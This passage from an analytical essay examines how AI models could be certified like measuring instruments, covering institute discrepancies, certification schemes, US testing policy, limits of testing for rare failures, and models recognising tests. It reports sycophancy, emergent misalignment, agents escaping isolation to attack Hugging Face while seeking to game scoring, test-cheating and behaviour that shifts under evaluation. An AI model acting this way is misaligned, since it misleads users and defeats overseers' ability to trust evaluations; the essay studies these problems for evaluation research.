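Another difference came from how the institutes counted runs. In Korea's scenarios, Singapore left out 17 runs that had reached a length limit, while Korea had none to leave out. If those runs count as failures, Model A's result is 12 out of 60 at both institutes. Model C's share of fully correct runs in Singapore falls from 65.4% to 56.7%, compared with 50.0% in Korea, so more than half of the original gap came from leaving those runs out.

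These differences could change a buyer's choice. In Korea's scenarios, Singapore found that Model B met 93.5% of the correctness criteria and Model A met 86.4%. Korea found that Model A did better, by 90.2% to 84.5%.

Guidance that the institutes agreed on in July deals with part of the problem. The group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but may vary the prompts and settings to find each model's best performance. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires reproducible evaluations. The Network's members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For a comparison like the CIPM's, they would also have to state their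 uncertainties in advance and publish every institute's result.

### What certifiers issue now

Companies can already get certificates that mention AI, but the main ones don't report a checkpoint's score.

France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, launched a certification for AI in 2021. Its auditors check how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains its AI systems. The certificate therefore covers a process, and a company could follow that process faithfully and still produce a poor model. LNE is also one of the bodies behind France's AI evaluation institute, so it may be better placed than most to measure models as well.

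ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. A certification body audits the organisation and usually returns each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The certificate covers how Anthropic manages its AI work and includes no score for any version of Claude.

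The EU AI Act's conformity assessment comes closer to assessing the product itself, because it applies to a high-risk AI system with a stated purpose. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside organisation, called a notified body, may have to take part for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act doesn't require an uncertainty budget for that figure. General-purpose models don't need a conformity assessment, although their providers have other duties.

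| Document | What it covers | Who checks | Where a measured score appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNE certificate | A company's process for developing AI | LNE | Nowhere on the certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management system | A certification body | Nowhere on the certificate |
| EU declaration of conformity | A high-risk AI system for a stated purpose | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | In the instructions for use |

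A company's processes and management are worth checking because they affect every model it makes, including models nobody has tested yet. But a buyer who wants to know how checkpoint M performs still needs a measurement of M.

### The United States in 2026

The US government has begun testing leading models, but outsiders can't see the tests. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework in which officials use classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to selected partners. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that it had completed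 the framework but didn't disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date.

Keeping some of this secret makes sense, since a detailed hacking test might help hackers. But nobody outside the government can repeat a measurement without knowing what it measures. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake.

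CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, would be the natural counterpart to a national metrology institute. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

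Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could be right. More money would help the centre measure more models, but outsiders could trust the results only if the centre published them whether or not they pleased the White House.

#### Proposals

The Center for Democracy and Technology surveys the many plans for outside testing in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) and warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors intend. The plans differ mainly in who would do the work. The options in the center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) include audits of particular uses, licensed private verifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside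 assessors who work inside AI companies.

The most developed federal plan is a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Under it, CAISI's director would license "independent verification organizations" to audit the largest developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the audits would take place twice a year, but says states would license the verifiers.

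The draft bill would still need to specify what a verifier's verdict applies to. The July 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general purpose and adaptability to many tasks. That definition doesn't identify a specific set of weights, so a certificate would also need to include a digest of the certified weights.

Illinois's legislature has passed a bill that requires independent audits. In California, the sponsors of two bills agreed in June to amend them so that together they would set standards for outside assessors, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

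### Public, private or mixed

#### A public issuer

A government laboratory doesn't depend on developers for its income. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that CAISI should publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified ones. Federal agencies could then require sellers to show which limits had been checked, by what method and with what uncertainty, which is much of what a calibration certificate contains. Taylor helped set up CAISI and now runs an AI company.

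The main objection to a public laboratory is that it depends on the government of the day for its money, leaders and freedom to publish, as the US centre's troubles illustrate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act independently. National metrology institutes are public bodies too, but few politicians care about small errors in their measurements, whereas a finding that a leading company's model is dangerous could affect the company's share price.

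Publishing the tests might also help developers game them. Taylor answers that governments publish their encryption algorithms and people trust them more for it. The comparison only partly works, because a good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows it, while a leaked test question loses its value. A public laboratory could publish its methods, uncertainties and results but keep the questions private. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly favours as much openness as possible, except for details that could help attackers or contaminate tests.

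#### Private issuers

Private verifiers can pay for scarce experts, and several of them can compete. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. The Federation of American Scientists notes that developers already choose many of their outside testers. A tester who fails a model may not get the next contract. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to be impartial, but that is harder for an AI verifier, which might have only five customers, than for an ordinary calibration laboratory, which has thousands and can risk losing one.

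Private testing can also protect companies without protecting the public much. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, for voluntary certification that would earn companies some legal immunity. The immunity would encourage companies to take part, but a mistaken pass could then leave an injured person with a weaker legal claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment may do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

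#### A mixed system

In most of metrology, an accreditation body checks the laboratory, the laboratory measures, and the customer or a regulator sets the limit. NIST's programme for encryption products, which Taylor cites as a precedent, also divides the work. Accredited private laboratories have tested the products since 1995, and the government validates the results for specific versions.

The Obernolte–Trahan plan is similar. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the plan, says that CAISI would define acceptable risk with help from other agencies and outside experts. Private verifiers would test the models, and an attorney general could ask a court to stop a dangerous release. Developers disagree about what the government should be able to do when a model fails a test. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*,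 Anthropic would let the government block a release, while OpenAI would give it an advisory role.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job, so that no company could choose a lenient one. This answers the strongest objection to private testing, but paying the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected to fail could stay out. For classified tests, the federation suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

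A mixed system has weaknesses of its own. The federal draft would shield verifiers from liability, which might attract more of them but would also reduce the penalty for passing a model carelessly. The agency that issues the licences needs enough experts to recognise bad work, and CAISI has struggled to keep even a director. Fathom also wants verifiers to examine models with their own tools and methods. That may uncover problems that a standard test misses, but Singapore and Korea got different results even with shared scenarios and a shared grader. Verifiers using different tools and methods could easily disagree about whether the same checkpoint is safe to release.

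A mixed system still seems the best of the three, provided that a licence depends on more than paperwork. Each year, the licensing agency could send every verifier the same checkpoint and the same private questions, in addition to the tests they design themselves, and publish each verifier's results by name. A verifier with an E_n of 1.3 would then have to find the fault or report a larger uncertainty before it certified any model.

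## Certifying a system whose ways of failing cannot be listed

If every licensed verifier tests M and gets the same score, they have established how M answers the questions they asked, but M's customers will ask others. Similarly, no laboratory can check a thermometer at every temperature, but its owner can usually trust it between the tested temperatures.

For example, a laboratory finds that a thermometer reads 0.1 °C too high at 60 °C and 0.3 °C too high at 100 °C. At 80 °C, where nobody tested it, the owner can subtract 0.2 °C and expect to be nearly right. The reasoning goes like this:

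1. The laboratory and the owner have a definite quantity in mind, and it is the same one.
2. They know which conditions affect the reading.
3. The error changes smoothly between the tested temperatures.
4. Therefore, the error at 80 °C lies close to the errors on either side of it.

At least one of the three premises fails for most of what a buyer wants to know about a general-purpose model. The model may still be very good, but when a premise fails, its results on tested inputs are much weaker evidence of how it will perform on untested ones.

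### Where the premises fail

#### A definite quantity

Unlike temperature, properties such as robustness and fairness have no agreed, rigorous definitions in machine learning, according to Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*. In ordinary software certification, an authority can define a property such as confidentiality first and choose the tests later. Anisetti and colleagues argue that for machine learning the definition has to include the test, because "robust against attacks" means little until somebody specifies how to make the attacks.

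Their example is a program that detects malware. The testers found no planted examples in its training data, so the data passed. But the developers had used neither of two training techniques that protect a model against attacks, and when the testers disguised some malware, the program detected none of it, against a required detection rate of 95%. A certifier who had defined robustness as clean training data would have approved the program.

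A malware detector has only one job, but a chatbot is supposed to be helpful and harmless whatever people ask it, and nobody has written down what that requires in every case. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) brings together certification experts from the aviation, rail and car industries. It lists the difficulty of writing a specification among the main obstacles to certification, even though it considers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they are used. A tester can choose a narrower quantity that can be defined, such as the number of invented discounts per 1,000 conversations, but the result then covers only discounts.

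#### Known conditions

Only a few conditions matter for a thermometer, such as how deep the probe sits and whether the bath is stirred. Physics explains why these matter and the colour of the bath does not. For M, any word in the user's request, the system prompt or the earlier conversation could matter, and testers have no theory for deciding which words they can ignore.

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software fails because of "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than because some identifiable stress is too high. An engineer who has to approve a bridge for 30 tonnes can load it with 40, but nobody knows what the equivalent overload would be for a program.

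#### A smooth response

The bridge test also relies on smoothness, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini warn that in digital systems a tiny change in the input can change the output completely, so testers can't assume that neighbouring inputs give similar results.

Language models are probably smoother than most programs, because a reworded question usually gets a similar answer, but a certificate has to cover the exceptions too. It is also unclear which inputs count as neighbours. No request lies between one for a jam recipe and one for tax advice in the way that 80 °C lies between 60 °C and 100 °C.

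Wang calculates how the number of test cases needed to verify a multi-step system grows with L, the limit on how abruptly the gap between confidence and accuracy can vary at each step. If L is 2 for each of ten steps, verifying the whole chain takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many test cases as verifying one step. The output of a search or another tool can change abruptly, so Wang treats its L as infinite, and then no number of tests is enough. This is a worst-case calculation, and real agents may behave better, but the tester would have to show that they do.

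### Three failures that the tests missed

#### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that failed to stop the update. Results on the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response.

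The users' approval was a poor check because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this contributed to the problem. The training and the trial therefore probably erred in the same direction. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the trouble.

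OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk, but none of the tests before release measured it. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests, though it concedes that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

#### Hostility after training on code

Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile on unrelated subjects. The effect depended on conditions that few people would have guessed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not appear when the code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice in several other fields has a similar effect, and that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the effect from a model trained on insecure code.

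Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is predictable. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the training examples in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice reduced the misalignment by about half.

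So the model's internal representation has some smoothness, even if the text does not. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, and a good average can include one terrible answer. They also knew what to measure, because Betley and colleagues had already found the failure. Their method may well predict how far a problem will spread, but only once somebody has noticed it.

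#### The test that attacked another company

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some details may be wrong, because METR's investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

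The trouble began because some of the test items were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not include the check they were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing.

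Testing one agent at a time, however often, would not have shown what hundreds would do together. The harness also mattered. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI had some warning of this failure. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or did not act on, several such signs. Although the team had seen part of the problem, that part was not on the list of things to test before the evaluations resumed.

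### Thermometers surprise their owners too

A new radio transmitter next door might disturb an electronic thermometer that has passed every test, and no certificate would list this risk. Calibration certificates are useful anyway, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a certificate for M.

But any fault in a thermometer produces a wrong temperature or none. The owner doesn't have to foresee the transmitter, because a second thermometer of a different type will probably disagree with the first. M's failures don't share a common form like this. A check for invented discounts won't detect flattery or an attack on another company's servers.

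M's copies also share all their weaknesses. Thermometers mostly break one at a time, while a request that makes one copy of M fail may well make all 5,000 fail. A design fault can also affect a whole batch of thermometers, but far fewer such faults reach buyers, because a thermometer is simple enough for engineers to find most of them before it is sold.

### What a clean record proves

A tester who can't list M's possible failures can still count the ones that occur. Suppose the tester sends M 3,000 requests, examines every answer and finds no failures. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a score doesn't work when there are no failures, but the tester can instead calculate how high the failure rate could be before finding none would be surprising.

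If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
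| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

M's real failure rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. To show that M fails less than once in a million requests, the tester needs about 3 million trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of requests. According to the paper, models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures, and the forecast depends on what counts as a failure. One of its comparisons used 9,000 answers from each model, but only 90 different prompts. If such a test found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for those 90 prompts would be 0.03%. But 90 is a very small sample of all possible prompts, so as many as 3.3% of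 them might still cause failures.

#### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers need much lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

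Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required rate, and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

Language models are easier to test in one respect. M answers a short request in seconds, and a laboratory can run many copies at once, so 3 million trials are expensive but possible. Long tasks are harder to test because, if each trial takes an agent a day, 3 million trials on 10,000 copies take 300 days.

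#### The next 26 seconds

Littlewood and Strigini ask what a clean record implies about the future. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester has no other reason to trust it, they calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. If we count requests instead of hours, then after 3,000 requests without a failure, M has an even chance of getting through another 3,000. At 10 million requests a day, those next 3,000 take 26 seconds.

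A tester with good reasons to expect better reliability can start from a more favourable estimate. But if the test is short for the reliability the tester wants to show, nearly all of the final confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

#### Wang's threshold

Wang finds a similar limit for calibration in the machine-learning sense. If the number of test cases multiplied by the model's error rate is below about 1, no method can reliably detect a gap between confidence and accuracy as large as the error rate. For a model that makes one error in 10,000 answers, the tester therefore needs at least about 10,000 cases. With fewer, the tester may well see no errors, and so can't tell whether the model's confidence was justified.

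In practice, a better model needs a larger test. Wang's theorem has the same consequence, although it does not apply to failure rates in general.

#### Requests like the real ones

These calculations all assume that the test requests resemble real ones. Suppose that 2% of real requests are of a kind missing from the 3,000 tests, and that M fails on a fifth of those requests. M then fails at least 0.4% of the time, or 40,000 times a day, which is four times the upper bound of 10,000 calculated from the test.

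Users also change what they ask. When someone finds a request that gets past M's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of people may try it the next day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such shifts, whether deliberate or accidental, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. The bound would also be worthless if M detected the tests and behaved better during them.

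In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after 20 years and found that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but other doubts now mattered more, such as whether the test harness and the method of judging the results were completely trustworthy. If M's AI grader can't recognise flattery, 3 million trials with no reported failures are no evidence that M doesn't flatter people.

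### What a certifier can still do

#### Certify a narrower use

Thermometer certificates cover a limited range, and M's could too. An airline might ask for a certificate that covers only questions about baggage. The tester could then define a wrong answer fairly precisely and collect a sample of real questions, which would largely restore the missing premises.

The airline also has to keep M within that range. A thermometer's owner can usually see from the reading that a vat is hotter than the certificate covers, but passengers can ask M anything. The airline would need a filter to block requests about other subjects, and filters make mistakes. If 5% of 100,000 daily requests are about other subjects, and the filter lets through one in 200 of those, M will answer 25 requests a day that its certificate doesn't cover.

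A narrow certificate would have given some protection against the hostile version of GPT-4o if its users had only asked it for code, though the code would still have been insecure. It would have helped little with the sycophantic update, because ChatGPT has no narrow purpose. OpenAI says people had started using it for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. In the hacking tests, OpenAI had set a narrow range by isolating the agents, but they escaped their isolation.

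#### Extrapolate from near misses

A tester can learn from failures that almost happened. If M has a 0.1% chance of answering some request harmfully, a single trial will probably show no harm, but the tester can often estimate the probability from the model itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

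The method gives every test request a risk score, which is higher the closer the model comes to failing. Let S(τ) be the fraction of requests that score above τ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction often follows a straight line:

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b.

Suppose one request in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3. Each extra point makes such requests ten times rarer, so the line predicts that one in a million will score above 6. If M usually fails above 6, the operator should expect about ten such failures in a day of 10 million requests, even though the tester never saw one.

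Jones and colleagues reported good predictions for behaviours that had not appeared in their tests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, had less success with real users' prompts labelled "toxic". The risk score depended on the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

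The forecast can fail because the line bends, or because the tests lack the kind of request that causes the worst failures. No forecaster can correct for missing requests if the common ones contain no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its highest risk scores fall on the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. With a small model and the toxic prompts, the typical reduction was about threefold. The training produces a new checkpoint, so a developer would have to do it before certification.

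Another approach deliberately makes failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model, collects its harmful answers, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 10 million tries, each occurrence in the unsafe version's output counts as a millionth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate the risk for one prompt at a time. Schwarzer and Niekum object that producing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test, and the attack on Hugging Face shows how much damage a test can do.

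All of these methods can predict a failure that no tester has seen, but only if somebody first names the kind of failure, such as an offensive word or a leaked password. In April 2025, a perfect forecast of offensive words would not have helped OpenAI predict the flattery.

#### Argue from several kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers often base it partly on tests, but they can add other evidence, such as the safeguards around the model and their record with earlier models. The combined evidence may be strong enough even if each piece is weak.

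Littlewood and Strigini found that combining evidence helps less than people expect. Suppose a developer has used the same method for ten products, all of which met a very strict requirement. With no other information, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. An 8% chance of missing the requirement is far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

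Safeguards also tend to fail together. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 0.01%. But suppose 1% of harmful answers are unusually hard to recognise, and each filter misses 90% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest. Even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, both filters miss about 0.8% of all harmful answers, so adding the second filter only reduces misses from 1% to 0.8%. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software, where programs that separate teams write for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

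A safety case can still be useful because writing one requires stating assumptions. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests would have relied on the assumption that the agents could not communicate with one another. A reviewer who asked for evidence of this might have found the team that had seen agents communicate in May.

The argument may also end with the conclusion that nobody can demonstrate the required safety. Littlewood and Strigini see this as a benefit of stating confidence as a probability, because the authorities can then decide openly whether to accept the risk, set a less strict requirement for the first years, or keep the system out of use. The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence, so Littlewood and Strigini set no universal limit, although others often credit them with one.

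#### Watch the system after release

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare failures. A side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people, so doctors keep reporting side effects after a medicine goes on sale.

An AI operator can act on such reports much faster than a drug company can. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update on a Friday, and two days of real use persuaded the company of a problem that its tests had missed. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. But this failure was frequent and easy to see, and a fast withdrawal can't undo serious harm that has already happened.

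Reports also have to reach someone who understands them. OpenAI's team saw the first signs in late May, but the company did not discover the attack until a security alert led it to do so about eight weeks later. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company was not running its monitors on those tests.

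The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. The law may not require this for models that a company uses only internally. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack.

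Monitoring solves one problem that no test before release can, because the requests are real. If M's operator reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen conversations a day and found no failures, reviewing 3 million would take about 33 months. But the count has to start again with each new version, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or one about every ten weeks. In ten weeks, the operator would review 210,000 conversations, which, if none contained a failure, would be enough to show that M fails less than once in 70,000.

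## Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike an operator who reviews real conversations, a tester sees only how M behaves in a test and has to assume that it behaves the same way in use. The owner of a thermometer makes the same assumption but rarely needs to state it, because a thermometer does not behave differently when someone is calibrating it. If it reads 0.3 °C too high in the laboratory's bath, it will do the same in any other bath at that temperature.

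### The Volkswagen case

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had sold about 480,000 diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

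The laboratories' instruments were accurate, and the cars would have passed every time the test was repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by 2014 because they measured emissions with portable instruments while driving the cars. One Volkswagen that met the emissions limit in the laboratory exceeded it on the road by a factor of 15 to 35.

Regulators then changed their tests. The EPA told carmakers it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions but declined to say which ones. The European Union brought in road tests it had begun to develop before the scandal. From September 2017, new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and from 2020 up to 1.43 times. The extra 0.43 allows for the larger uncertainty of portable instruments, so regulators accepted a less precise measurement in order to measure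 real driving.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code that made cars behave differently during emissions tests, and investigators later found it. A model could learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, and an inspector would have no line of code to find because the behavior would be in the model's weights.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability may still behave as usual during a test. It may also behave differently because it recognises the test, and may do so to gain something, such as a better score. The ability, the change in behaviour and the purpose each need separate evidence.

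*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts that included both. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the human baseline was 92%.

Later models do better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

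| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Voiced suspicion of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of the scheming tests. Counting voiced suspicions may therefore miss much of what a model can recognise. Asking the model directly may overstate how often it suspected a test while working, because the question introduces the idea.

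Voiced suspicion is also hard to compare between models. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found voiced suspicion in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or only written its suspicions down less often. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

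Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show why this matters for a certificate. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside its test enclosure in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In the tests used for UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

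Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings. A judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The 43% would include cases where the model refused a request because it suspected a test as well as cases where it complied for that reason.

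### Changing what the model believes

An experimenter can't isolate the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested by comparing transcripts with and without that suspicion, because the scenarios that arouse it may also be the most likely to prompt misbehavior. The experimenter has to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

A model may behave differently if it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with an opportunity to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable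 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change when they told a model only that it was being evaluated. Naming the evaluation's true objective and naming a false one shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. These findings may be compatible with peralice's result, since peralice's line also said what the benchmark measured.

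Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' behavior in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the reverse of the Volkswagen pattern, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's objective. For instance, a model that misidentifies a test of caution as a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work. A certifier therefore cannot assume that tests always make a model look better than it is.

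Researchers can also use activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers a model computes internally. Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. This would worry a certifier because it suggests that a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the pattern for "this is a test" may overlap with the pattern for refusing a request. Steering could then change refusals directly, even if the model's belief about the test had no effect on them.

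### Motives and mistaken beliefs

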